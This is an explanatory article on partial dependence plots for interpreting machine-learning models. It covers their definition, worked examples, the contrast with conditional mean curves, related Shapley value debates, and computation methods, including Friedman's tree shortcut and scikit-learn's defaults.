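# Partial dependence plots and the standard deviation of the curve as a sensitivity measure

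## What is a partial dependence function?

A partial dependence function gives a model's average prediction for each value of one input, with all the other inputs kept at their values in the data. Its graph is called a partial dependence plot, or PDP. Analysts use these plots to inspect models whose formulas are too long or complicated to read. Some also use the standard deviation of the curve as a single measure of how strongly the model responds to the input.

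A model here is a prediction function f that takes a list of input values and returns a number. The inputs are also called features or predictors. For example, a model of bicycle rentals may take a day's temperature, humidity, wind speed and season and return the expected number of rentals. Each day in the data is one case. Partial dependence only requires that a computer can evaluate f at any combination of inputs, so any such function counts as a black box, even if people can read its formula.

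### The problem of many inputs

A function of one or two inputs can be plotted directly. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, lists the options: a curve for one numerical input, bars for one categorical input, a contour map or mesh surface for two numerical inputs, and a row of panels when one of the two is categorical. A model with ten inputs can't be plotted in any of these ways.

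Plotting the output against a single input can obscure the relationship between them, because the other inputs also vary. Schonlau and Welch give an example in *Screening the Input Variables to a Computer Model Via Analysis of Variance*, using a simulation of environmental policy and the world economy with 41 inputs. In their scatter plot of 500 runs, an index of human development appeared to rise only slightly with economic innovation in the northern countries. When they averaged out the other inputs, the same trend was very strong.

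Holding the other inputs fixed, say at the middle of their ranges, also removes the variation they cause, but the resulting curve can depend on the values chosen. Wind may put off many cyclists on a mild day but very few on a freezing one, when hardly anybody rides anyway, so a curve for wind speed at 20 degrees would be a poor guide to January. Schonlau and Welch decided against fixed values for this reason. Partial dependence instead uses the values that occur in the data. In effect, the analyst draws one curve for every case, using that case's own values for the other inputs, and averages the curves.

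### Definition

The definition uses a few terms from statistics. The joint distribution of several inputs gives the frequency of each combination of their values. The marginal distribution of some of them gives the frequency of their values regardless of the others. In data on people, for example, the joint distribution of height and weight shows that tall people tend to be heavy, while the marginal distribution of weight shows only how common each weight is across everyone. The expectation of a quantity, written E, is its average over a distribution. The standard deviation is the square root of the mean squared distance from that average, and it measures how far the quantity typically lies from the average.

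A model is additive if it is a sum of functions of one input each, such as 3x₁ + x₂², where raising x₁ by one always adds 3. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another, as in the product x₁ × x₂.

Let S be the input under study, or the few inputs under study, and let C be the complementary inputs, meaning all the others. Write x_S for a chosen value of S. Write X_C, with a capital, for the complementary inputs treated as random. The partial dependence function of f on S is

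PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) dP(x_C),

where P is the marginal distribution of the complementary inputs. The result is a function of x_S alone, since the averaging has used up everything else.

In practice the distribution is unknown and the analyst has n cases. The mean over the cases then replaces the expectation:

PD(x_S) ≈ (1/n) × [f(x_S, x_C of case 1) + f(x_S, x_C of case 2) + … + f(x_S, x_C of case n)].

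To compute one point of the curve, the analyst overwrites the studied input with the same value in all n cases, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model on the altered cases and averages the n predictions. Repeating this for other values of the studied input gives the rest of the curve. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a textbook chapter on the method, describes the overwriting as forcing all data points to assume the value. Its example of a categorical input is the season in a model of bicycle rentals. Setting every day's season to "summer" and averaging the predictions gives the value for summer, and the same procedure gives the values for the other three seasons.

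Each case keeps its own complementary values, which preserves any relation among the complementary inputs. If humid days in the data tend to have little wind, they still do after the analyst overwrites the temperature. Only the relation between the complementary inputs and the studied input is lost, because every case contributes to every point of the curve. Averaging only over cases that actually have the value x_S would preserve that relation and give a different curve, the conditional mean curve.

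*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) points out that, for a model learned from data, the sample formula makes two approximations. It uses the fitted model in place of the true relation between inputs and outcome, and the mean over the cases in place of the integral. Averaging over more cases shrinks the second error but not the first. Someone who only wants to know how the fitted model behaves can ignore the first error, but both matter for learning about the outcome itself.

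S can contain any number of inputs. If it contains two, the function is a surface giving the model's joint partial dependence on both. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) describes the two extreme cases. If S contains every input, the partial dependence function is the model itself, because no inputs are left to average over. If S is empty, the function is a constant equal to the model's average prediction over the data. S usually contains one or two inputs so that people can view the function as a plot.

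The model's output must be a number so that it can be averaged. When a model sorts cases into classes, f is commonly the predicted probability of one class, and each class gets its own curve. Friedman plotted a score for each class that is related to the logarithm of its probability. The choice of scale matters because the average of the logarithms of several probabilities is generally not the logarithm of their average.

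### A three-case example

In this example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and the data set has three cases, with (x₁, x₂) equal to (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 4). The input under study is x₁, so C contains only x₂, whose values in the data are 2, 0 and 4. The table lists the nine predictions used in the calculation.

| x₁ set to | Case with x₂ = 2 | Case with x₂ = 0 | Case with x₂ = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
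| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The last column gives the partial dependence function, which equals 2, 4 and 6 at x₁ = 1, 2 and 3. These points lie on a straight line whose slope, 2, is the mean of x₂.

The standard deviation of these three values serves as a sensitivity measure for x₁. Their mean is 4, and their differences from it are −2, 0 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 8. Dividing this sum by the number of values minus one gives 4, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 2.

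Only three of the nine predictions are for actual cases. These are 2, 0 and 12, on the diagonal of the table, whereas the curve's values are 2, 4 and 6. The middle point of the curve is what the model would predict on average if all three cases had x₁ = 2. Raising x₁ by one adds 2 to the prediction for the first case, 0 for the second and 4 for the third, but the curve shows only the mean of these increases.

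### When the curve recovers the model

In two situations the average keeps the exact shape of the model's dependence on S. Suppose f is a sum, f = g(x_S) + h(x_C). Then g(x_S) is the same in all n terms of the average and comes out of it unchanged, so that

PD(x_S) = g(x_S) + the average of h(X_C).

If f is the sum of a function g of one input and a function of the other inputs, the partial dependence function for that input is g plus a constant. For f = x₁ + x₂ and the same three cases, the partial dependence on x₁ takes the values 3, 4 and 5, each equal to x₁ plus the mean of x₂. A linear regression model without product terms is also a sum of this kind, so its partial dependence on any input is a straight line whose slope is that input's coefficient.

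Suppose instead that f is a product, f = g(x_S) × h(x_C). By the same reasoning

PD(x_S) = g(x_S) × the average of h(X_C),

and the function is g stretched or shrunk by a constant factor. The three-case example is of this type, with g(x₁) = x₁ and a factor of 2. Friedman concluded that for sums and products partial dependence gives a complete description of how the model varies with the chosen inputs. The claim for products needs one exception. If the average of h happens to be zero, the curve is flat whatever g looks like.

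Most models are neither pure sums nor pure products. For these, Friedman called the average a useful summary provided the shape of the dependence on S does not change too much with the complementary inputs. To check this, he suggested in the same paper picking a few cases at random, plotting the model's output against x_S with the complementary inputs fixed at each case's values, and seeing how far these curves stray from the average. He also suggested putting strongly interacting inputs into S together, so that the joint surface shows the interaction that averaging would otherwise hide.

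### Origin

Friedman introduced the plots in a paper about boosting, which builds one large model by adding together many small decision trees. A decision tree predicts by applying a series of simple tests to the inputs, and each new tree partly corrects the errors of the sum so far. A person can read one small tree, but not the 500 trees in the model for one of the paper's data sets. The plots were meant to make such models easier to interpret.

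The data set described 13,317 garnets from around the world, and the model predicted a garnet's titanium content from ten other chemical concentrations and the type of geological region. Gallium, zirconium and manganese oxide had the most influence, so Friedman plotted the partial dependence on each of them and on each pair. The surface for gallium and zirconium showed a strong interaction that two separate curves could not have shown. When either was at its lowest, the other had little effect on the prediction, and that effect grew as the first increased. A second data set held 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area. An additive model of income, which single-variable curves describe completely, was about as accurate as more complicated models. Predicted income rose with age up to the 45 to 54 bracket and then fell.

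Friedman presented partial dependence functions in work on boosted trees, but the definition uses only the model's predictions, and he recommended them for any "black box" method, including neural networks, support vector machines and nearest neighbours. He thought a collection of partial dependence plots could seldom depict a model comprehensively but could often give helpful clues.

The averaging itself is older. Since at least the late 1970s, statisticians have treated runs of slow computer simulations as experiments. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) fitted a fast predictor, now usually called a surrogate model, to the results of a limited number of runs. Such a model can have dozens of inputs and is no easier to picture than a boosted tree model. Buck's doctoral thesis from the same circle of researchers, *The Design and Analysis of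 Computer Experiments* (1993), gives a formula that integrates the predictor over all inputs except one and subtracts the overall mean. Buck plotted the result against the remaining input and called it that input's main effect. Schonlau and Welch define main effects by the same kind of integration and trace their use to the 1989 paper, which had an example with six inputs, and to a 1992 paper by Welch, Buck and others, which had one with twenty.

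Main effects and partial dependence differ in two ways. A main effect has the overall mean subtracted, which shifts the curve without changing its shape or standard deviation. The more important difference is the region of averaging. Buck integrated evenly over the whole range that the experimenter had chosen for each input, whereas Friedman averaged over the cases in the data. In the three-case example, an experimenter interested in values of x₂ from 0 to 10 would get an average x₂ of 5 and a line with slope 5, but averaging over the data gives a slope of 2. Both slopes are valid for different purposes. An engineer choosing a design has a range of options but no population of cases, while someone who has fitted a model to survey answers has a population and usually wants the average over it.

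### Present uses

Both lines of work continue. In machine learning, analysts use the plots to see what a fitted model has learned, and common software such as the Python library scikit-learn can draw them. In engineering, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, survey tools for explaining surrogates, which save computing time but make it harder to see how the inputs affect the physical response. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) builds on partial dependence functions to study how strongly a design responds to each variable. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, combines the two lines of work by fitting a machine-learning model to data that cannot be collected again under controlled conditions, computing the same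 average over cases as the sample formula above, and basing a sensitivity index on the variance of the resulting curve.

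## Why average over the marginal distribution?

In a partial dependence function, every case contributes to every point of the curve, whatever its actual value of the studied input. Friedman rejected the alternative of averaging only the cases that have the value in question, such as using only the warm days in the data to find a model's average prediction for warm days. This may seem more natural, but the resulting curve mixes the effect of the studied input with the effects of other inputs that vary along with it.

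### Two ways to average

The alternative is the conditional mean curve, here written CM:

CM(x_S) = E[f(X_S, X_C) | X_S = x_S] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) dP(x_C | x_S).

P(x_C | x_S), where the vertical bar means "given", is the conditional distribution of the complementary inputs, meaning their distribution among cases where the studied input equals x_S. Partial dependence uses P(x_C) instead, so it weights the complementary values the same way at every point of the curve, whereas the weights in the conditional mean curve change with x_S.

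In the three-case example from the previous section, each value of x₁ occurs in only one case, so the conditional mean curve runs through the three actual predictions, 2, 0 and 12, while the partial dependence function takes the values 2, 4 and 6. The conditional mean curve drops to 0 at x₁ = 2 because x₂ happens to be 0 in that case, not because raising x₁ from 1 to 2 lowers the model's output.

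If the studied input is continuous, hardly any two cases share the same value, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional mean by averaging over cases with nearby values. Apley and Zhu (2019) illustrate this in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* with 200 cases in which x₂ is always nearly equal to x₁. To compute the conditional mean at x₁ = 0.3, they use only cases with x₁ near 0.3, where x₂ is also near 0.3. Partial dependence instead combines x₁ = 0.3 with all 200 values of x₂. Some of these combinations are unlike any case in the data, and the model's predictions for them may be poor.

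Apley and Zhu call the graph of the conditional mean curve an M plot, short for "marginal plot". The name is unfortunate because the curve averages over the conditional distribution, not the marginal one. They point out that the R package gbm uses "marginal plot" for partial dependence plots, so the term is ambiguous unless the formula is given.

Friedman objected that the conditional mean curve also contains apparent effects, which arise only because the studied input is associated with the others. In regression, this problem is called omitted variable bias. If income depends on both education and age, and a regression includes only education, the coefficient for education absorbs part of the effect of age. Apley and Zhu compare an M plot to a regression of this kind. *PDP and Correlated Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns readers not to think of partial dependence as the effect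 of one input with the others ignored. The conditional expectation ignores the other inputs, whereas partial dependence accounts for them by averaging over them.

Randomly shuffling the studied input's values among the cases preserves each input's marginal distribution but removes the association between the studied input and the others. Apart from sampling error, the conditional mean curve of the shuffled data is the partial dependence function of the original data. If the studied input was already independent of the others, the two curves also coincide in the original data.

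### Sums and products

As the previous section showed, partial dependence recovers the shape of g when the model is a sum g(x_S) + h(x_C) or a product g(x_S) × h(x_C). Both results require the average of h(X_C) to be the same at every point of the curve. Averaging over the marginal distribution of X_C ensures this, even if the inputs are correlated, because that distribution does not depend on the value chosen for x_S.

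With conditional averaging, the average of h can change along the curve. For a sum, the conditional mean curve is

CM(x_S) = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C) | X_S = x_S].

With conditional averaging, the added part depends on x_S. In data on people, for example, average weight rises with height. If a model adds a term for height to a term that increases with weight, the conditional mean curve for height will usually include some of the weight term.

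For a product, the conditional mean curve is

CM(x_S) = g(x_S) × E[h(X_C) | X_S = x_S].

Here the multiplier of g varies with x_S, which can bend the curve or even turn a rise into a fall.

Friedman wrote that conditional averaging gives the right term or factor only if the joint density of the inputs is the product of the marginal densities, that is, if the inputs are independent. Independence is necessary for the result to hold for every possible h. For a particular h, it is enough that the average of h is the same at every value of x_S. Suppose a coin toss decides whether x₂ equals x₁ or −x₁. The inputs are dependent, but x₂ averages zero at every value of x₁, so the conditional mean curve of x₁ + x₂ is still x₁. Conditional averaging fails for x₁ + x₂², where the curve is x₁ + x₁² because x₂² always equals x₁².

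The result for products does not help when h averages zero. Apley and Zhu discuss the model x₁ × x₂, where both inputs average zero and have correlation r. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Partial dependence is zero everywhere for both inputs, even though the model's output depends on both. For normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the conditional mean curve for x₁ is r × x₁², which is U-shaped when r is positive.

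Apley and Zhu doubt that recovering the factor g is desirable when the inputs depend on each other. A small increase in x₁ changes the prediction by x₂ times that increase. If the correlation is strong and positive, x₂ mostly has the same sign as x₁. The prediction therefore tends to rise with x₁ where x₁ is positive and fall where it is negative, and a U-shaped curve shows this better than a flat line. They are defending their own method, accumulated local effects, which here gives a U shape with half the curvature of the conditional mean curve. They also call the debate largely academic, arguing that nobody should interpret single-input curves in isolation when interactions are strong.

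Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, disagrees, since single-input plots are usually the first step of an analysis and should make sense even if there are interactions. Her example is the model

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1 × x₁ × x₂,

with normally distributed inputs whose means are 10 and 50. The partial dependence on x₂ is the line 210 + 0.5x₂, whatever the correlation between the inputs. The conditional mean curve is 192 − 0.94x₂ + 0.036x₂² if the correlation is 0.9, and 228 + 1.94x₂ − 0.036x₂² if it is −0.9. At the mean of x₂, its slope is 2.66 in one population and −1.66 in the other, although the model is identical. Grömping knew of no scientific recommendation in favour of M plots. She judged partial dependence to be the only conceptually convincing method of the three, provided that the model also predicts well for combinations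 of inputs that are rare in the data.

### A linear example with correlated inputs

Even without an interaction the two curves can differ a great deal. Let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

where b₁ and b₂ are fixed coefficients. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. For such inputs the average of x₂ among cases with a given x₁ is r × x₁. With r = 0.9, for example, cases with x₁ = 2 have an average x₂ of 1.8.

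Partial dependence uses the overall mean of x₂, which is 0:

PD(x₁) = b₁x₁ + b₂ × 0 = b₁x₁.

The conditional mean curve uses the mean of x₂ at the given x₁:

CM(x₁) = b₁x₁ + b₂ × r × x₁ = (b₁ + r × b₂)x₁.

Both curves are straight lines. The table compares their slopes for three models, with r = 0.9.

| Model | b₁ | b₂ | Slope of partial dependence on x₁ | Slope of conditional mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
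| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The model in the top row does not use x₁, yet its conditional mean curve rises steeply because cases with a high x₁ usually have a high x₂. For x₁ + x₂, the curve is nearly twice as steep as the model's response to x₁. For x₁ − x₂, the curve is almost flat, although the model's output rises by one unit for each unit of x₁, because x₁ and x₂ tend to rise together and nearly cancel in most cases. Since x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, the slopes in the table are also the standard deviations of the curves over the distribution of x₁. A sensitivity score computed from the conditional mean curve would therefore rank x₁ as important in the model that does not use it and as almost irrelevant in x₁ − x₂.

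If r is 0, both slopes equal b₁, as they must when the inputs are independent.

Averaging over the marginal distribution resembles controlling for the other inputs in a regression. In *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024) prove that the slope of an input's partial dependence function equals its coefficient in ordinary linear regression. They propose this slope as a counterpart to the regression coefficient for any machine-learning model. The slope of the conditional mean curve, b₁ + r × b₂, is the coefficient an analyst would get by regressing the model's predictions on x₁ alone.

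### What each curve is for

Suppose a hospital has a model that receives a patient's height and weight but calculates the dose of a drug from weight alone. A programmer checking whether height affects the calculation should look at the partial dependence on height, which is flat. A pharmacist who wants to know how large a dose the model typically gives to tall patients needs the conditional mean curve, which rises because tall patients tend to be heavier. If the pharmacist relied on the flat line, they would order too little of the drug for a ward full of tall patients.

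Both curves are correct in this example. Partial dependence describes how the average prediction changes when one input changes and the others keep their distribution. The conditional mean curve describes the average prediction among cases with a given value of that input. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes more generally between statistical, predictive, functional and causal relevance. In the dosing model, height is functionally irrelevant because changing it never changes the prediction, but it is statistically associated with the dose.

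Conditional averaging can also create false patterns that are harder to recognise. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) covers models that predict the time until an event such as death. It reports that, when inputs are dependent, the conditional approach can make an input with no influence appear to have an effect that changes over time.

The best argument for the conditional mean curve applies when an analyst cares more about the data than about one particular model. If two inputs are highly correlated, very different formulas can fit the data almost equally well. With r = 0.9 in the linear example, the predictions of the models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ have a correlation of about 0.97. Their partial dependence curves for x₁ have slopes of 2 and 1, while their conditional mean curves have slopes of 2 and 1.9. For a third model, 2x₂, the partial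 dependence slope is 0 and the conditional mean slope is 1.8. A small change in the data might lead a fitting procedure to pick a different one of these formulas, which would change the partial dependence drastically but hardly move the conditional mean curve. This stability is useful for describing the data, but it is a disadvantage for someone who has to find out which of the three formulas a company is using.

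### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about the same choice for Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a single prediction among the inputs. An analyst starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the inputs of one case one at a time, and records how the expected prediction changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the change from revealing it, averaged over all possible orders. While some inputs remain hidden, the analyst has to average over them, using either their marginal or their conditional distribution. This literature usually calls the marginal average "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". When only one input has been revealed, the marginal average equals the partial dependence function at that input's value, and the conditional average equals the conditional mean curve there.

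In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue for the marginal average. They use a model that ignores one of its inputs, like the top row of the table above, and object that conditional averaging gives the ignored input a share of the credit. They also wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values, with better approximations of the conditional expectation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for applications in risk management, objecting that marginal averaging evaluates the model at combinations of inputs that never occur, and that highly correlated inputs can then receive implausibly large attributions.

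Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the application. In one example, they used health survey data on 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had no importance with marginal averaging but some with conditional averaging, because it is correlated with inputs that the model uses. They suggest that conditional averaging could therefore help detect bias. If a lender removes a sensitive characteristic from a model, the remaining inputs may still act as proxies for it, but marginal averaging assigns the removed characteristic no importance. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also reveal such proxies.

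Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments, one for each side of the debate. In the first, they fitted a logistic regression to loan data to predict whether applicants would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and then set up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal averaging. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the marginal ranking was guaranteed to do at least as well as any other. Logistic regression is linear in the logarithm of the odds, which is the scale they used, and in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Setting the input to its mean lowers the prediction by exactly that amount.

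The other experiment used measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 and some random noise. They then fitted a lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to keep only a few inputs from each group of correlated ones. Ranking the genes by conditional averaging identified more of the 40, because this method spreads credit to genes that the lasso dropped in favour of correlated ones. An elastic net, which tends to share weight among correlated inputs, worked about as well with marginal averaging. It took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculations took six hours. The advantage of conditional averaging in this experiment therefore came partly from compensating for the lasso's tendency to drop correlated inputs.

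Chen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI, because the goal is to explain the model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this treats a value judgement as a finding. Whether the model or the data matters more depends on who is asking, and a test that measures success by changes in the model's output already favours being true to the model.

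How much the choice matters varies by data set. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares rankings of inputs under the two kinds of averaging using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings and is around 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was between 0.80 and 0.82 for insurance data but only between 0.47 and 0.58 for California house prices. The largest changes involved strongly correlated inputs, such as latitude and longitude. In a simulation with correlated inputs, the marginal version identified the correct pair of inputs more accurately. The paper keeps marginal averaging as the default and recommends reporting both versions when inputs are strongly correlated.

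## How is it computed, and what does it cost?

A short program can compute the sample formula for partial dependence with any model. It can be slow, because the model has to make a prediction for every case at every point of the curve. Much faster methods exist for models built from decision trees. The oldest of these is still the default in some common software, but it does not always give the curve in the definition.

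### The general algorithm

The algorithm overwrites the studied input with the same value in all n cases, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for each of the K values in a grid. Greenwell (2017), in a paper on the R package *pdp*, which draws the plots, notes that this needs K passes over the data. One curve therefore takes n × K predictions, which is nine in the three-case example and a million with 10,000 cases and 100 grid values. The grid for the joint surface of two inputs contains every combination of their values, so it has K² points and the surface takes n × K² predictions, or 100 million with 10,000 cases and 100 values per input. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, and plotting all of them would take 19 billion predictions.

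Each grid value can be processed independently, so several processors can share the work, and Greenwell's package supports this. Another R package, plotmo, can put all the altered copies into one long table and run the model on it, which saves a little time but uses more memory. By default, plotmo does much less computation, making only one prediction per grid value with the other numerical inputs at their medians. If the model has no interactions, the resulting curve has the same shape as the partial dependence function. Otherwise, its shape depends on the fixed values, as in the example of wind speed and cycling.

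The general algorithm also produces individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which the faster method doesn't. The K predictions for a single case, with its other inputs fixed, form that case's ICE curve. An analyst who keeps the predictions before averaging them gets all n ICE curves without further computation.

### Choosing the grid

The simplest grid is every distinct value of the studied input in the data. Greenwell uses data on house prices in 506 districts of Boston, where the average number of rooms takes 446 distinct values. Computing the curve at all of them takes 446 passes over the data, or about 226,000 predictions. Greenwell considers this unnecessary and also draws the curve with 30 evenly spaced values, and then with only the whole numbers from 3 to 9.

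Evenly spaced grid points work badly if the cases are concentrated in a small part of the range. Suppose 90% of the payments in a data set are below $100 but the largest is $1,000. A grid of ten evenly spaced values from $100 to $1,000 would have only one point at or below $100. The alternative is to use quantiles, which divide the cases into groups of equal size. This puts most of the points where most of the cases are but leaves wide gaps elsewhere. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier recommendation to prefer quantiles to even spacing. The spacing can also change the standard-deviation index, because it determines how much each part of the curve counts.

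By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* function uses a grid of 100 evenly spaced points between the input's 5th and 95th percentiles, according to its reference page. The curve therefore leaves out the extremes, where data are scarce. If the input has fewer than 100 distinct values, the function uses those values instead. Users can also supply their own grid.

Any grid can miss a narrow feature of the curve. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a higher risk of fraud for customers who leave their salary at the form's default value of 60,000. The curve spikes at this single value, and even a grid of 1,000 points may miss it.

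For models made of decision trees, a finite grid can capture the curve exactly. Each test in a tree compares an input with a threshold, such as "age below 40", so the curve is flat between neighbouring thresholds and can change only where the input crosses one. The grid therefore needs only the thresholds that the trees use for the studied input. Wettenstein and colleagues call the result a full PDP. For the payment amount in a data set on card fraud, 66 points were enough, while 100 evenly spaced points still put some of the jumps in slightly wrong places. A smooth model such as a neural network has no such thresholds, so the analyst can only try a finer grid and see if the curve changes.

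### How many cases to average over

The other way to save predictions is to average over a random subsample of the cases. This introduces sampling error. Heiß and colleagues show that, for a given model, the variance of the estimated curve at the value x_S is

Var[f(x_S, X_C)] / n,

where the numerator is the variance of the individual predictions at x_S, that is, of the heights of the ICE curves there. The standard error is the square root of this expression. If the predictions at some grid value have a standard deviation of 10, then the average of 100 cases has a standard error of 1, and the average of 10,000 cases has a standard error of 0.1.

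The formula usually overstates the error in the curve's shape. The analyst uses the same cases at every grid value, so a subsample with unusually high predictions tends to raise the whole curve. If the model is a sum g(x_S) + h(x_C), the choice of cases changes only a constant added to the curve, so a single case is enough to recover the shape of g exactly. But if the model is the product x₁ × x₂, the slope of the curve for x₁ is the mean of x₂ in the subsample, so a subsample with an unusual mean of x₂ gives the wrong slope.

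Heiß and colleagues prove more generally that once the average height is subtracted from the curve, its sampling variance comes entirely from interactions between the studied input and the others. They checked this on a known formula with samples of ten to a million cases. The curve's mean squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size for an input with an interaction, and was negligible at every sample size for an input without one.

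The subsample size needed depends on the model. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, tested this on 96 public data sets. They used partial dependence functions to split each model's predictions into contributions from single inputs and from combinations of inputs, and measured the average size of each contribution. Among the largest contributions, results from a subsample of 50 cases differed from the full-data results by more than 30% in 18 of the data sets, and results from 100 cases did so in 9. They suggest computing the curves with, for example, 100 cases and then 200, and using a larger sample if the curves differ noticeably.

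Choosing the cases more carefully can also reduce computation. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) replaces random sampling with kernel thinning, which picks a subset whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. Kernel thinning often achieved the same accuracy with half or a third as many model evaluations.

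Analysts also disagree about whether to average over the cases used to train the model or over new ones. There are usually more training cases, but the model may fit them too closely, which could distort the curve. Heiß and colleagues compared the options in simulations where they knew the true curve. They found no noticeable bias from using the training data, even for deliberately overfitted models. Setting aside 20% of the cases for the plot usually made the error slightly larger, because it left fewer cases for fitting the model and for averaging.

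For one overfitted model trained on 1,250 cases, they also measured how much the curve varied when they repeated the whole procedure with new data. Only about 3% of this variance came from averaging over a limited number of cases. The rest came from differences between the fitted models, which averaging one model over more cases cannot remove. Cross-validation reduced the variance by nearly half. The analyst fits five models, each on four fifths of the data, computes each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves. This is useful for estimating the true relation, but the averaged curve no longer describes any single model.

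### Friedman's shortcut for trees

For decision trees, Friedman proposed a method that needs no pass over the data at all. It relies on numbers that a program can store when it builds the tree, namely the share of training cases that went each way at every split. To find the height of the curve at a chosen value of the studied input, the program goes through the tree from the top, starting with a weight of 1:

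- If a split uses the studied input, the program follows only the branch that fits the chosen value and keeps the weight unchanged.
- If a split uses another input, the program follows both branches and multiplies the weight for each by the share of training cases that took it.
- At each leaf it reaches, the program multiplies the leaf's prediction by the current weight. The sum of these products is the result.

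For a model that adds up many trees, the program does this for each tree and adds the results. The work depends on the size of the trees but not on the number of training cases. A tree with six levels of splits has at most 64 leaves, so for a model of 100 such trees, the program visits at most 6,400 leaves per grid value.

The shortcut made sense in 2001, when computers were far slower. Its weakness is that the share stored at a split near the bottom of the tree describes only the training cases that reached that split, and those cases may differ from the data as a whole.

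### A tree for which the shortcut fails

Suppose a tree is trained on 100 cases. It first splits on x₁, sending the 50 cases with low x₁ left and the 50 with high x₁ right. Both sides then split on x₂ at the same threshold. The inputs are strongly associated, so most cases on the left have low x₂ and most on the right have high x₂. The tree predicts 0 wherever x₂ is low and 1 wherever it is high.

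| | Cases with low x₂ (prediction 0) | Cases with high x₂ (prediction 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left side, low x₁ | 45 | 5 |
| Right side, high x₁ | 5 | 45 |

The partial dependence on x₁, computed from the definition, is flat. Overwriting x₁ with a low value sends all 100 cases to the left. The 50 with a low x₂ get a prediction of 0 and the other 50 get 1, so the average is 0.5. Overwriting x₁ with a high value sends all cases to the right and also gives an average of 0.5. A flat curve is correct here because the model's predictions depend only on x₂.

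The traversal gives a different result. For a low x₁, it goes left with a weight of 1, then follows both branches of the split on x₂ with weights of 45/50 = 0.9 and 5/50 = 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For a high x₁, the weights are reversed and the result is 0.9. The traversal therefore produces a steep rise for an input that has no influence on the predictions.

The values 0.1 and 0.9 are the average predictions among the cases with a low and a high x₁, so for this tree the traversal computes the conditional mean curve. If the tree instead splits on x₂ first and then on x₁, the shares at the x₂ split come from all 100 cases, and the traversal gives the correct value of 0.5. It also gives 0.5 for a tree with a single split on x₂. The traversal therefore gives a different curve for one of the three trees, even though all three make the same prediction for every possible case.

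A tree-building program would normally split on x₂ first in this example, because that split separates the outcomes perfectly. But random forests, which average many trees, often consider only a random selection of inputs at each split, so some trees can easily split on x₁ first.

The disagreement can be small in real data. *Partial Dependence Trees* fits a small tree to survival on the Titanic, using only whether a passenger was an adult man and whether they travelled first class. The definition gives average predictions of 0.707 for passengers who were not adult men and 0.169 for adult men, while the traversal gives 0.718 and 0.164. For first class, the two methods agree exactly, because the tree splits on being an adult man first and the shares at that split come from all passengers. The article concludes that the traversal computes the conditional mean, but the results for first class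 do not support this as a general rule.

### What scikit-learn does

scikit-learn offers both methods. It calls the general algorithm "brute" and Friedman's traversal "recursion". The default setting is "auto", which picks "recursion" for several common tree-based models, including its gradient boosting models and random forests for regression, and "brute" for everything else. Someone who plots a boosted tree model with the default settings therefore gets the shortcut. To get the curve in the definition, they have to select "brute".

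The reference page for scikit-learn's function lists further differences between "recursion" and "brute". Only "brute" can produce ICE curves or weight the cases. For classifiers, "recursion" always plots the model's internal score, not the predicted probability. For the older of the library's two families of gradient boosting models, it also leaves out the starting prediction to which the trees are added. This normally shifts the curve by a constant, but it makes the values wrong if the user has chosen a starting prediction that varies between cases.

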